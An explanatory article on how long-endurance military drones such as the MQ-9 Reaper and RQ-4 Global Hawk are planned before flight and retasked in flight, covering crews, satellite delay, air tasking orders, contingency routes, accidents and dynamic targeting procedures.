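# Planned missions and in-flight tasking of long-endurance drones, and the limits their autonomy needs

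## What are long-endurance drones, and who directs them?

A long-endurance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that can stay airborne for roughly a day or more while people on the ground direct it, often by satellite. Armed forces use these drones mainly for surveillance, for example of roads, ships, borders or a single house, and some of the drones also carry weapons. Before take-off, planners write a mission plan that fixes the route, tasks, limits and fallback actions, and they can check each part against the others. Once the drone is in the air, commanders can give it new objectives or constraints, which is called dynamic tasking, but nobody has checked these new instructions in advance. A single flight often uses both a mission plan and dynamic tasking.

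Many in the U.S. Air Force dislike the word "drone". In *Consolidating the Revolution*, Deptula (2017), a retired Air Force general, points out that in military usage a drone is a flying target, and that the word suggests a self-directing machine. He prefers "remotely piloted aircraft" because these aircraft need a great deal of human work to achieve anything. He sorts the large ones into two classes. Medium-altitude aircraft, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, nominally fly up to 30,000 feet and operate over hundreds of miles. High-altitude aircraft, such as the RQ-4 Global Hawk, fly well above that on missions of more than 1,000 miles.

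### The two aircraft

General Atomics builds the Reaper, a propeller aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, current as of January 2025, lists a remote crew of two, a load of up to eight Hellfire missiles, and a range of 1,150 miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's 2026 entry, *MQ-9 Reaper*, lists an endurance of 27 hours, or 34 for the extended-range version with external fuel tanks, and a ceiling of 50,000 feet.

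The range and endurance look hard to reconcile, since the aircraft would cover 1,150 miles in five hours at its listed cruise speed of 230 miles per hour. The range may be the distance to a working area where the aircraft can still linger before flying home. It is probably not the distance the aircraft can fly before running out of fuel. Fuel figures support the longer endurance times. According to data in the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper lost in August 2025, the aircraft was burning 163 pounds an hour late in its flight. At that rate, the standard 4,000 pounds of fuel would last about 24 hours and the extended-range load of 6,000 pounds about 37, ignoring the climb and any reserve.

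The Air Force has 182 Reapers and plans to keep 140 of them through 2035. They are vulnerable to air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts at least seven lost to Houthi forces around the Red Sea in 2025 and about a dozen over Iran.

The Global Hawk is an unarmed jet built by Northrop Grumman, with a wingspan of about 131 feet. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4 Global Hawk* fact sheet, whose figures date from October 2014, lists an endurance of more than 34 hours, a ceiling of 60,000 feet and a crew of three. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Global Hawk* entry for 2026 lists a slightly lower endurance of 32 hours or more. The Air Force has only nine left in service as reconnaissance aircraft, all of a version whose radar tracks moving ground vehicles. Congress has put off their retirement from 2027 to at least 2030.

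### The crew and the people behind it

A Reaper crew operates the aircraft from a ground control station. The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator runs the cameras and radar and guides the weapons. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, connects them to the intelligence they need. Official crew figures leave out the coordinator, but SatNews (2009) reported a three-person team in the United States for each patrol, and the third member was presumably the coordinator.

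Before drone crews had a coordinator, they got their targets from a planning cell in a tent next to the control station. *Predatory networks*, an essay on the geography blog Geographical Imaginations, describes this arrangement, drawing on an MIT thesis by Timothy Cullen, an Air Force officer who interviewed Reaper crews in 2009 and 2010. In the 1990s, crews of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had little contact with anyone outside their station. A headquarters in Italy sent the cell between 50 and 300 places to photograph, and the cell passed a list of them to the crew by telephone or through the tent flaps. The pilot then programmed the autopilot to fly from one target to the next. In 2003, a single coordinator inside the station replaced the cell.

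By the time of Cullen's interviews, crews were talking by voice and in secure chat rooms with commanders, military lawyers, image analysts and troops on the ground. The pilot operates the controls, but much of the direction comes from people elsewhere.

The Global Hawk's official crew of three includes two pilots because it covers two control stations. One pilot launches and recovers the aircraft, and the other flies the mission, monitoring the aircraft's condition, changing its track from a workstation and talking to air traffic control. While the aircraft is flying, the sensor operator, who sits with the mission pilot, can revise the list of things to photograph.

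### Remote split operations and the satellite delay

For most of the Reaper's history, two crews have shared each flight, an arrangement called remote split operations. A launch and recovery crew near the runway handles takeoff over a direct radio link, which works only while the ground antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. That crew then hands control to a mission crew, usually in the United States, who fly the aircraft by satellite until they hand it back for landing. The Air Force began working this way in 2003, with Predator crews in Nevada sending their commands through a relay station in Germany.

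The arrangement keeps most of the people at home, but some pilots were posted near the runway because of the delay in controlling the aircraft by satellite. A command passes through ground networks, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video returns by the same path. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the one-way delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds. Nearly all of the lower figure is the 0.24 seconds a radio signal needs to reach a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres up, and come down again. A pilot who moves the stick must wait for both the command and the returning video, so the result appears after 0.5 to 2 seconds. SatNews gave a 2-second delay, the top of that range, as the reason for local landing crews.

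That delay makes manual takeoff and landing impractical. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, concluded that delays above one second deprive a pilot of the real-time feedback needed for effective manual control. The pilot sees no response to a correction and makes another, and then both take effect.

Thirtyacre measured something similar in a harsher setting, putting 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights with varying delays between their controls and the aircraft. With short delays, the pilots rolled past the position they wanted. From 0.75 seconds upwards, they also struggled to control their airspeed. On a scale from -1 (worst position) to 1 (best), a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their score by about 0.4 in the high-speed fights. Reapers aren't flown in dogfights, so the score does not carry over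 to their landings, but the overshooting plausibly does. In level cruise the delay hardly matters, because the autopilot holds the aircraft steady and a turn can begin two seconds late.

Software has since removed much of the need for the second crew. Until 2021, every Reaper landing required a specialised crew at the destination (Air Combat Command, *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*, 2021). That year the Air Force tested an automatic take-off and landing system. The pilot activates a pre-planned profile and monitors it (Rio Rosado, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, 2021). The delay matters far less because the aircraft makes the quick corrections on board. In one exercise, 10 maintainers travelled with the aircraft, whereas earlier deployments had needed about 55 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*).

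The official descriptions have shifted accordingly. The Air Force's January 2025 fact sheet still described splitting control between two crews as the Reaper's main way of operating, but Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) described a crew in the United States controlling the entire mission by satellite. In August 2025, a contractor was still supplying local launch and recovery pilots at sites around the world. The delay may also shrink. GA-ASI, the manufacturer, reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that early tests with low-orbit satellites, which are far closer to the aircraft, cut it significantly.

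### Plan, task, objective and constraint

Suppose a regional government sends a drone to watch a coastal road after a week of heavy rain. The objective is to find landslips before drivers reach them. The mission plan has the aircraft fly up and down the road from six in the morning until midnight, photographing four bridges every hour. The plan also sets the flying height, the fuel needed to get home, and what the aircraft does if the connection to its crew fails, which is called a lost link. Each round of photographs is a task, a piece of work that serves the objective. The mission also has two constraints, which are that the aircraft must land with an hour's fuel left and must stay out of the local airport's approach path.

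At two in the afternoon, the emergency office asks the crew to look for a walker missing in the hills. The crew has a new task and a new objective. The old constraints still hold, because the aircraft needs its reserve wherever it flies, and there may be a new one, for instance if a rescue helicopter is working low in the same valley. The plan was correct at six o'clock, but its route, timings and lost-link instructions were all written for a flight over the road.

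The crew can trade one objective against another, but it can't trade away a constraint. It might skip two rounds of bridge photographs to search for the walker, though reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it. An instruction's tone doesn't determine whether it is an objective or a constraint. An official who shouts "don't stop until you find her" has still stated an objective, so the crew must turn for home when the fuel reaches the reserve.

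### Automation and autonomy

Automation means carrying out a response someone specified beforehand, such as holding an altitude or following a route, while autonomy means choosing among actions, such as deciding which of two vehicles to follow when they part. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since any program with an "if" in it makes choices in a limited sense. A useful test is whether a person decided beforehand what the machine should do in a given situation.

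By that test, nearly everything the Reaper does on its own is automation. It flies a programmed route, takes off and lands along a stored profile, guards against a stall and tries to restart a failed engine. People decide where it goes, what it watches and whether it fires. The Global Hawk's pilot controls it through a navigational track rather than flying by hand, so more of its ordinary flying is automatic. People still choose the track and what to photograph.

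Tvaryanas describes a less clear-cut case, in a Predator control station built for flying several aircraft at once. The sensor operator could point the camera, and the software could adjust the flight path on its own to keep the operator's chosen picture steady, within an area the pilot had set. Automation can also reduce the number of people needed without leaving any choices to the aircraft. For example, one operator can now control up to three Reapers.

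### What changes in twenty hours

Long endurance lets a crew keep watching after the first thing it came to see has gone, but it also gives the plan more time to go out of date as vehicles leave, weather worsens or a unit elsewhere gets into trouble. Over the Balkans in the 1990s, Predator users at first waited up to 72 hours for a picture they had requested. The wait later fell to 48 hours, and eventually changing tasks during a flight became standard. The air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions across a theatre, usually covers 24 hours, and a Reaper can fly for longer than that.

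The people involved also change during a long flight, as crews, commanders and analysts finish their shifts. In a review of fatigue research, Tvaryanas cites a study in which Predator crews' reaction times lengthened by 7 to 18 per cent over an eight-hour shift, and 92 per cent of crew members reported moderate to total boredom. He suggests changing operators after six to ten hours. A 20-hour flight would then need at least two crews and perhaps four, and each new crew would at first know less than the one it relieved.

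The Reaper lost on 31 August 2025 shows the distances and hours involved. Its crew was at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota while the aircraft flew over the Middle East. The engine failed after nearly 19 hours, while the aircraft was returning from its mission. The sensor operator had been in the control station for eight hours, so others must have run the cameras earlier in the flight. The pilot, who had been supervising operations, had just taken the controls during a shift change to cover a colleague's toilet break. The investigators wrote in one place that the pilot had received a changeover briefing, and in another that the pilot had not specified whether there was one. They attributed the failure to a chafed wire in the fuel system and found no sign that supervision played a part.

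The aircraft tried to restart its engine after five seconds and again nearly six minutes later. The crew tried twice more by hand. A liaison officer then gave them a new objective, which was to land softly and damage the aircraft as little as possible. The crew added their own condition, to keep away from populated areas, and changed the landing site a few times on the way down to satisfy both.

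## How is a mission planned in advance, and what does the plan secure?

Two groups plan a military drone flight before take-off. Staff at a theatre headquarters decide days ahead which aircraft will go where. Then, usually the day before the flight, the squadron and its crew work out how one aircraft will carry out its part of the plan.

### The order for the theatre

The headquarters, which the Air Force calls an air operations center, produces air tasking orders in a repeating cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) divides the cycle into six stages. Commanders set objectives, planners choose and study targets, and other planners match aircraft and weapons to them. Staff then write and send out the order, units plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the results. In practice the stages overlap, and planners often go back to an earlier one.

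A 24-hour order usually takes 44 to 96 hours to produce. Detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before the order takes effect, so work on Friday's order would start on Tuesday. It takes this long because ground crews must prepare the aircraft, aircrews must plan, and some aircrews have a long way to fly. The order must also account for requests from the other parts of a joint force, such as its ground troops, which mostly plan on cycles of 72 to 96 hours.

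Since an order takes longer to prepare than to carry out, several are always in progress, and on that Friday there would be at least five. Crews would be flying Friday's order while staff wrote Saturday's, chose targets for Sunday's and set objectives for Monday's. Analysts would still be assessing Thursday's, and perhaps earlier ones, because results can take days to come in. These figures date from November 2016, and each theatre can set its own timetable. The exact hours may also have changed, since the U.S. Air Force has a newer edition of its operations doctrine, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0, Operations* (2025).

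Crews must read several other documents with the order. The airspace control order governs who may use which blocks of air, and when. Special instructions cover radio plans, code words and the level of risk a crew may accept. Rules of engagement limit the use of force. Reconnaissance crews also receive messages specifying what to collect.

A 32-hour Global Hawk flight always spans at least two orders and can span three. Some long-range combat aircraft take off before headquarters has published the order that covers their time over the target, so their crews have to work from the latest draft and any updates to it.

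The order also can't include targets that nobody has found yet. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners use deliberate targeting for targets they identify in time to put in the order. Those they identify too late go through dynamic targeting, which can take minutes.

### The plan for the aircraft

Pilots of ordinary aircraft file a flight plan, a short form that gives air traffic control the route, altitude, timing and fuel. NASA's *Mission Planning Requirements Document* (2005), a draft on high-altitude drones, treats the flight plan as one part of a larger mission plan, which also includes whatever the aircraft needs to achieve its objectives. Some drones of the time, such as the Global Hawk, carried the whole mission plan on board from take-off, while others received it over a data link as they flew.

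The current rules for planning a Global Hawk flight are in Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), a manual dated 2 April 2026. Before each flight, the crew must plan for:

- weather, fuel, and take-off and landing performance
- the mission's objectives and what the sensors will collect
- restricted and prohibited airspace, and threats
- departure and arrival, including contingency routes
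- emergency and alternative airfields for each phase of the flight
- communications

The crew must also review the air tasking order and its accompanying documents. Failing to do this planning is an offence under military law.

Planners build the route in advance as a computer file that crews can reuse. Unit leaders approve each file and post it to a list of plans that crews may fly anywhere in the world. Before approving a file, they consider whether its flight path is predictable enough to minimise first loss of life, and then damage to property. At the briefing, the crew goes over the plan's name, number and checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the checksum doesn't match that of the approved file, the crew has a different version.

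The crew must understand the mission as well as have an approved file for it. Global Hawk crews may fly over different parts of the world from one day to the next, and each area has its own rules. Squadron commanders therefore normally give a crew six hours to plan together, and always at least four. Crews can do all their planning on the day of the flight if everyone has flown in the area before. An earlier manual, the U.S. Air Force's *E/RQ-4 Operations Procedures* (2019), set the same norm and minimum, but its same-day option could leave a crew with three and a half hours from reporting for duty. The 2026 manual raised that to four hours.

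This dedicated planning is required for sensitive reconnaissance, for exercises, and for any crew with a member who is new to the area. Reconnaissance missions also require it if any crew member has not flown in the area for 45 days. Crews who only launch the aircraft, land it, or fly it to and from the area are exempt, but they may not carry out the mission itself.

That exemption can cut a flight short. Suppose bad weather delays take-off by three hours, and the last crew of the day has prepared only to fly the aircraft home. That crew's shift now begins while the aircraft is still over its surveillance area. Air Combat Command then requires the flight to end early, even if the aircraft has plenty of fuel and a valid route. A senior commander, normally a major general or above, can waive the planning requirement for an important reconnaissance mission, but only in writing and for one mission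 at a time.

The pilot in command can also hold the aircraft on the ground. If the pilot delays a mission because of a condition, the aircraft must not take off until that condition improves, and no commander may give the same mission to another pilot under the same conditions.

### Routes for when something fails

Much of the plan is for contingencies. Planners join extra routes to the main one, and the aircraft's software can select them without a pilot. These routes, which Air Combat Command calls stitched routes, cover lost communications, a return to base, a major emergency and an abandoned landing.

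The engine-failure routes show how much work planning involves. Without its engine, a Global Hawk has about 45 minutes of battery power for controlled flight and can glide about 150 nautical miles. Planners therefore try to keep an approved emergency airfield within that distance along the whole main route. Where they can't, whoever ordered the mission accepts the risk. Planners also choose crash sites in case no airfield is suitable, in unpopulated areas or in water away from shipping lanes and oil rigs.

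Planners may load only approved airfields and crash sites into the plan. Air Combat Command's director of operations approves those inside the United States. In other countries, the host government approves them, working with the senior American defence official there. A crew usually can't get this approval while an aircraft waits overhead, so a new task outside the planned area may take the aircraft beyond the reach of any approved emergency airfield.

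### What the check secures

Checking a plan in advance gives planners time to compare its parts with each other and with a model that includes terrain, airspace, forecast weather and the aircraft's rate of fuel burn. If the plan passes, the flight will satisfy every constraint the planners tested, provided that the model is accurate and the aircraft follows the plan.

Fuel is the simplest example. A Global Hawk pilot must plan to land with at least 1,200 pounds of it. Planners can add up the fuel needed for each leg, allowing for forecast winds, and check that enough will remain. They can do the same for each contingency route. If a route falls short, they can change the plan before takeoff, when they have more choices than a crew that discovers the shortage halfway through the flight.

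Wind affects which airfields a drone can reach in a glide. If the glide lasts as long as the battery, covering 150 nautical miles in 45 minutes requires an average ground speed of 200 knots. An unexpected 40-knot headwind would cut the distance to 120 nautical miles, putting an airfield 140 nautical miles away out of reach, even though the planners had correctly counted it as within range in calm air.

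Some limits also depend on who ordered the flight. Normally a Global Hawk needs a cloud base of at least 1,000 feet and two miles of visibility to take off. On a mission ordered by higher headquarters, it can take off with cloud down to the ground and about 1,600 feet of visibility along the runway. Commanders have relaxed part of the weather limit for important missions, so it is not a strict constraint, and planners have to know which limit applies to each flight.

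### How a plan goes stale

A plan is stale when its assumptions no longer match the aircraft's task, position or surroundings, even if the plan is intact and the aircraft can still follow it exactly.

Suppose the coastal road is half an hour from base, and the plan has the drone leave the road at midnight and land with an hour's fuel. The crew then sends it to search for the missing walker in hills an hour from base. If it burns fuel at the planned rate and still leaves at midnight, it will land with half an hour's fuel, which breaks the constraint. The lost-link route, a straight line back to the road, was safe when the drone was flying along the coast, but it may now cross a ridge.

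Air Combat Command schedules repeat checks because the surroundings can change even when the task doesn't. Planners review every mission plan once a year and check it for obstacles when published flight information changes. They should re-evaluate main and alternative airfields every two years and emergency airfields every three. If a change at an airfield affects safety, they withdraw the airfield's approval until someone fixes the problem or updates the plans.

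Other checks lose their value within hours. Before take-off, the forecast must show acceptable weather from two hours before the planned landing to two hours after it. On a 32-hour flight, that forecast will be more than a day old when the aircraft lands. The list of equipment that must work before take-off governs only the decision to depart, so it stops being binding once the aircraft is in the air and doesn't guarantee that the equipment will keep working.

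Crews repeat some of the checks. Before entering the area where they will collect intelligence, they review fuel, airspace, threats, weather, the alternative airfield and the lost-link plan. Each new pilot goes through many of the same items at a shift change. These reviews can catch an outdated plan if the crew knows what has changed and has time to work out the consequences.

The rules for changing a mission in flight are much shorter than the rules for planning one. Crews may make a change if it is operationally necessary and does not compromise flight safety, and the pilot must make sure the whole crew acknowledges it. The pilot must also notify the squadron and headquarters of any large departure from the planned task, such as extending the flight by more than 30 minutes. No minimum planning time applies. This gives the crew the flexibility it needs, but the pilot may have only minutes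 to make the kind of checks that several people had hours to make before take-off.

### A plan that the aircraft followed into the desert

A plan can also be wrong from the start. On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, stopped, and then accelerated to 155 knots (about 178 miles per hour) when it should have taxied slowly off the runway. It veered into the desert and its nose gear collapsed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2000) put the damage at $5.3 million, including the sensors.

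Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the Air Force blamed the accident on a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots, which the aircraft followed. The error came from the software that planners used before the flight. Colonel James Heald, who led the investigation, blamed "a combination of known software problems" between two programs, one for planning Air Force missions in general and the other for details specific to the Global Hawk. The checks on the finished plan missed the speed, and once the aircraft began to move, its handlers had no time to stop it.

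The bad command was in a part of the plan that the aircraft would not normally have used. The crew had cut the flight short because of a temperature problem in the equipment bay. Heavy air traffic at Edwards then forced the aircraft onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. Nobody had validated that plan's taxi commands, which had the aircraft speed up and turn right, as it would after take-off.

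Contingency routes are hard to check because there are so many of them. If a plan has 300 waypoints, each with a separate route for three kinds of failure, planners must check 900 routes. The aircraft will probably never fly them, so ordinary flights won't expose their mistakes. In 1999, planning a Global Hawk flight took weeks or months, and the test staff were working on at least five plans at a time. The staff changed their validation procedures after the accident.

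More time might have helped, but the case is also a reason to check simple limits separately. A reviewer can see that 155 knots is too fast for taxiing without understanding the whole mission. A rule rejecting any taxi speed above 30 knots, for example, would have caught the error whichever contingency plan the aircraft was using.

Even a sound route can depend on the crew acting at the right moment, sometimes just after their equipment has failed. On 6 August 2021, a pilot's workstation locked up while a Global Hawk was flying near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, and the aircraft had to return on a preprogrammed route. For it to descend as planned, the pilot had to cut the ground station's connection before the aircraft reached the start of its approach. The aircraft failed to descend as planned and crashed in a field. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report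 Released* attributed the failure to descend to the pilot not cutting the connection in time.

### Changing the route in flight

The Global Hawk's designers expected it to fly a finished plan from beginning to end. During the test flights of 1999 and 2000, Air Force operators found ways to make it photograph targets outside the plan, partly by tricking its software. In the master's thesis *Dynamic Route Replanning*, Pritchard (2000) argued that many common reconnaissance situations needed more human involvement than the system allowed. The thesis sketched an in-flight replanning system and reported better results with it in scenarios that existing replanning systems handled badly.

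In November 2021, the Air Force gave Northrop Grumman a contract for a Global Hawk software upgrade called Dynamic Mission Operations, or DYNAMO. Northrop Grumman's *NGC Awarded Mission Planning Contract to Increase Global Hawk Operational Flexibility* (2021) described it as a way to reroute the aircraft during a mission when conditions changed, whether from natural or human causes. Pilots could already override the planned route, so the main gain was probably speed, as FlightGlobal presented it.

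A crew needs to draw a new route quickly, but the route also has to avoid terrain and closed airspace, leave enough fuel, and connect to emergency routes that work from the aircraft's new position. Otherwise, the crew's contingency plans will still be based on the old route. Northrop Grumman did not explain in its announcement how DYNAMO would check any of these requirements.

It is also unclear whether the upgrade ever entered service. In 2021, the company said it was on track for 2023, but neither the company nor the Air Force appears to have announced its arrival since. The chapters on planning and normal operations in the April 2026 manual don't mention it, but this is weak evidence because a manual can cover a task without naming the software used for it.

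The budget doesn't settle the question either. HigherGov's *RQ-4 UAV*, a summary of U.S. budget papers, shows development spending on the aircraft falling from $163 million in 2021 to $37 million in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2024. The Air Force requested nothing for 2026. The aircraft therefore still had development money in the year DYNAMO was due, but little afterwards to finish a late project. In September 2022, the Air Force also cancelled a related programme to modernise the ground stations.

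If DYNAMO did arrive, the basic rule on changes stayed the same. Its wording in the 2026 manual is almost identical to that in the 2019 one.

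## How is a Reaper given new tasks in flight?

A Reaper crew usually gets a new task by radio or in a secure chat room, either from staff at a headquarters or from the ground unit the aircraft is supporting. The crew often prompts the task by reporting something it sees on the aircraft's video. The first Predator crews, who flew over Bosnia in the 1990s, had no such influence and worked through a list drawn up by a headquarters.

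### From taking pictures to taking part

Even after in-flight task changes became standard, the crew had little say in them. The Predator was still experimental, and security rules kept classified information out of its control station, so every message from a commander or analyst went through the planning cell in the tent outside. The cell also encrypted the video and sent it to commanders in the field and to 10 to 12 image analysts in the United States. The analysts saw a poorer picture than people in the theatre did, and their answers came back slowly. Geographical Imaginations quotes Timothy Cullen describing the crew in this period as "a passive source of data".

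The 1999 war in Kosovo gave commanders a reason to want more from the Predator than live video. According to a 2022 history of the drone from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, commanders at the air headquarters in Vicenza, Italy, could see a Serbian tank on the video and would try to guide strike pilots to it by describing the scene. The Predator could not supply coordinates accurate enough for an attack and had no laser to mark the target. The Pentagon had fitted Predators with laser designators by the end of the war, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* reports that the fighting stopped before any crew could use one on a target.

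Cullen's *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (2011), the MIT thesis behind the blog's essay, gives the fullest account of what changed next. Cullen, a fighter pilot, interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts, and watched training flights at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. He found that better communications explained only part of the change. Crews also rearranged the control station and their own duties so that they could help assess threats and contribute to commanders' decisions, instead of only gathering data. They built working relationships with the people they communicated with during missions, and their commanders travelled to Iraq and Afghanistan to meet the ground troops.

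The biggest change came when the Air Force armed the Predator, because a crew could then act on what it saw, watch the result and adjust. Cullen writes that "Predator pilots became decision makers". One Reaper unit, the 42nd Attack Squadron, changed its vocabulary to match. Its sensor operators spoke of flying a "targeting pod", as fighter crews do, and it called its intelligence coordinator an "intelligence crewmember". Cullen thought the squadron chose these words partly to make its crews more assertive.

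Cullen's interviewees had an incentive to describe their work as important, and censors removed parts of the thesis before its release. The changes in who could talk to whom are easier to confirm than the changes in attitude. Both show that crews took more part in decisions, but not that the decisions were better.

### Planned, on-call and unplanned targets

Military planners call almost anything they might act on a target, including a place they only want to photograph. In its joint targeting doctrine of 2018, the U.S. Department of Defense sorts targets by how much planning has already happened:

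- Scheduled targets have a set time, such as an ammunition depot that aircraft will strike at 06:00.
- On-call targets have a planned action but no set time. Staff may have chosen a weapon for use against a rocket launcher, for instance, and be waiting for someone to find it.
- Unscheduled targets are already known, but nobody selected them for the current cycle or expected to be able to reach them.
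- Unanticipated targets are ones that nobody knew about or expected to find there.

Staff plan for on-call targets in advance but normally act on them through dynamic targeting, the process for targets outside the day's plan. A Reaper suits this work because it can wait nearby for hours. Planners can also prepare for targets they haven't identified by predicting where these might appear and agreeing on blocks of airspace for attacks.

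A scheduled target can become urgent too. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a bridge that ground troops want destroyed at a particular moment to trap an enemy force. If the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to use the bridge for an attack, the ground commander may want it destroyed sooner.

Some targets are hard to classify as deliberate or dynamic. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* gives the example of a target that staff had selected for action, but that an unassigned sensor found and an unassigned aircraft struck. The definitions would allow either label. For a crew, the label probably matters less than how much of the work is already done. With an on-call target, staff may have settled the legal limits and the choice of weapon, leaving the crew to find the target and confirm what it is. With an unanticipated target, all of this remains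 to be done in flight. The Department of Defense applies the same general intelligence standards to deliberate and dynamic targets, but accepts that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail.

The Air Force reissued its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition adds requirements for reducing civilian harm and treats dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission. The steps and authorities described here come from the previous edition, so some details may have changed. The working procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which is not public.

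### The six steps

Suppose a Reaper crew is watching a village for signs of an attack and sees three men lift a mortar out of a truck. The Air Force divides what happens next into six steps, which its staff often call the kill chain:

1. **Find.** The crew detects a possible target and reports it. Commanders should already have told the crew what kinds of thing to look for.
2. **Fix.** The crew and analysts confirm what the object is and exactly where it is. They may borrow another aircraft's sensors, and they estimate how long the truck is likely to stay.
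3. **Track.** Someone keeps the truck in view. If it disappears under trees, they have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again.
4. **Target.** Staff decide what effect they want and which weapon or other means could produce it. They check the no-strike list, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval.
5. **Engage.** The crew receives the order, confirms that the target is hostile and attacks.
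6. **Assess.** The crew or another aircraft looks at the result, and staff decide whether to attack again.

The fourth step can take longest because it has the most requirements. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes, so staff save time by starting this step while the crew is still tracking. The steps also apply to actions that harm nobody, such as dropping supplies. Staff can also search recorded video to see where the truck came from, which may give the crew a new place to watch.

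A Reaper can carry out much of this sequence alone because it has both cameras and weapons. In such cases, the Air Force expects finding and fixing to happen almost together. It says the later steps may not need lengthy approval, but in practice approval can still take hours.

### Who can redirect the aircraft

At the air operations center, the combat operations division runs the current day's order. It looks for aircraft that could take on a new task, including aircraft already flying towards something less important. The U.S. Air Force allows such a diversion only when commanders rank the new target above the planned one. The division's staff can often decide whether to take a surveillance aircraft off its planned work, but sometimes the air commander may have to decide.

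The air commander can redirect any aircraft under his or her operational or tactical control. If an aircraft belongs to another part of the force, such as the army or navy, that part's commander has to agree. An infantry unit can therefore ask for a Reaper but cannot take one from someone else.

Permission to send an aircraft somewhere doesn't include permission to attack. For a planned strike, the crew normally holds the authority to attack once senior commanders have approved the mission, subject to the rules of engagement and other instructions. If the target was not in the order at take-off, the crew may need clearance from someone else, such as a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. For some politically sensitive targets, only someone above the theatre commander can give clearance. For other targets, the Air Force wants commanders to delegate this authority to whoever has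 the best information and can speak directly to the crew.

The crew also has a say. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the Reaper's counterpart to the Global Hawk manual, applies the same safety condition to changes in flight. It also prohibits crews from deliberately staying past "bingo" fuel, the amount they need to get home with the required reserve.

### Voice, chat and the controller on the ground

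Before a Reaper takes off, the aircraft or control station must have a working radio or another suitable way to communicate, and the U.S. Air Force counts chat as one. A chat room lets several people read the same message and leaves a written record, which helps when a crew is dealing with a headquarters and a distant team of analysts at once. Speech is quicker than chat, and a soldier under fire can use it without looking at a screen.

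In a strike near friendly troops, the main voice is the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who works with the ground commander and directs air attacks. *Cleared hot*, an account by Thompson, a member of the Air Force wing at Creech in Nevada, describes how an unplanned strike worked when Predators were still in service. Most of the wing's strikes were unplanned.

First the crew tells the controller what it has found, or the controller points out a target to the crew. The controller takes the case to the ground force commander, who works with a targeting specialist to estimate the harm to civilians and with a military lawyer to check that the attack would be legal. If the commander is satisfied, he seeks approval from the first one-star general in his chain of command. The controller then sends the crew the plan of attack in a standard nine-line message, and the pilot briefs the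 sensor operator on how they will deliver the weapon. The crew attacks only after the controller gives clearance.

This process can take from a few minutes to several hours. One pilot told Thompson about attacking fighters who were 15 metres from friendly troops, when a long wait could have been fatal. When a Reaper is following one person and no one is in immediate danger, the crew can wait, and watching for longer may help them identify the person. Thompson was writing for the wing's public affairs office, so the account describes how the process should run, as told by the people who ran it. The rank of the approving officer may differ between theatres.

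### Calling off an attack

If something changes before the crew releases a weapon, the controller can order the crew to abort. The crew then holds fire, resets and waits. The earlier clearance no longer counts, and the controller must give a new one once the attack again meets the legal requirements and the limits on civilian harm.

After release, the crew may still be able to steer the weapon away. The Reaper's Hellfire missile can follow a laser spot that the sensor operator holds on the target. If the controller orders it, the sensor operator moves the spot to somewhere the explosion will hurt nobody, and the missile follows. In the strike Thompson describes, the countdown to impact starts at ten, so the controller may have only a few seconds to notice a problem and speak. The sensor operator then has to react, and the satellite link adds a delay. If a person walks into view in the last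 two or three seconds, it may be too late to divert the missile. The crew also needs an empty place to send it, which is harder to find in a town than in open country.

### One flight, three changes

An invented flight shows how much can change in 20 hours. A Reaper takes off at 04:00 with 4,000 pounds of fuel and is due to land at midnight. It burns 160 pounds an hour throughout, close to the rate recorded on the aircraft lost in August 2025. The crew must reach the final approach with at least 400 pounds left, the normal minimum in the U.S. Air Force manual for a Reaper without extended-range tanks. The aircraft must also stay at least ten miles from an international border. Its planned task is to watch a road for people burying bombs.

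| | Original plan | Change at 10:00 | Change at 15:00 | Change at 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Spot people burying bombs | Warn a convoy of ambushes | Stop mortar fire on the convoy | Find the crew of a crashed helicopter |
| Area | Road, 1 hour from base | Valley, 1 hour 40 minutes from base | One compound in the valley | Hills, 2 hours 30 minutes from base |
| Supported unit | First battalion | Second battalion | Second battalion | Rescue force |
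| New rules | Watch and report | Keep above helicopters in the valley | Attack only when the controller gives clearance | Rescue commander directs aircraft near the crash |
| Must carry over | | Fuel reserve, border limit, rules of engagement | All of these, and the convoy's position | Fuel reserve, border limit, rules of engagement, number of missiles left |
| Bingo fuel | 560 pounds | About 670 pounds | About 670 pounds | 800 pounds |

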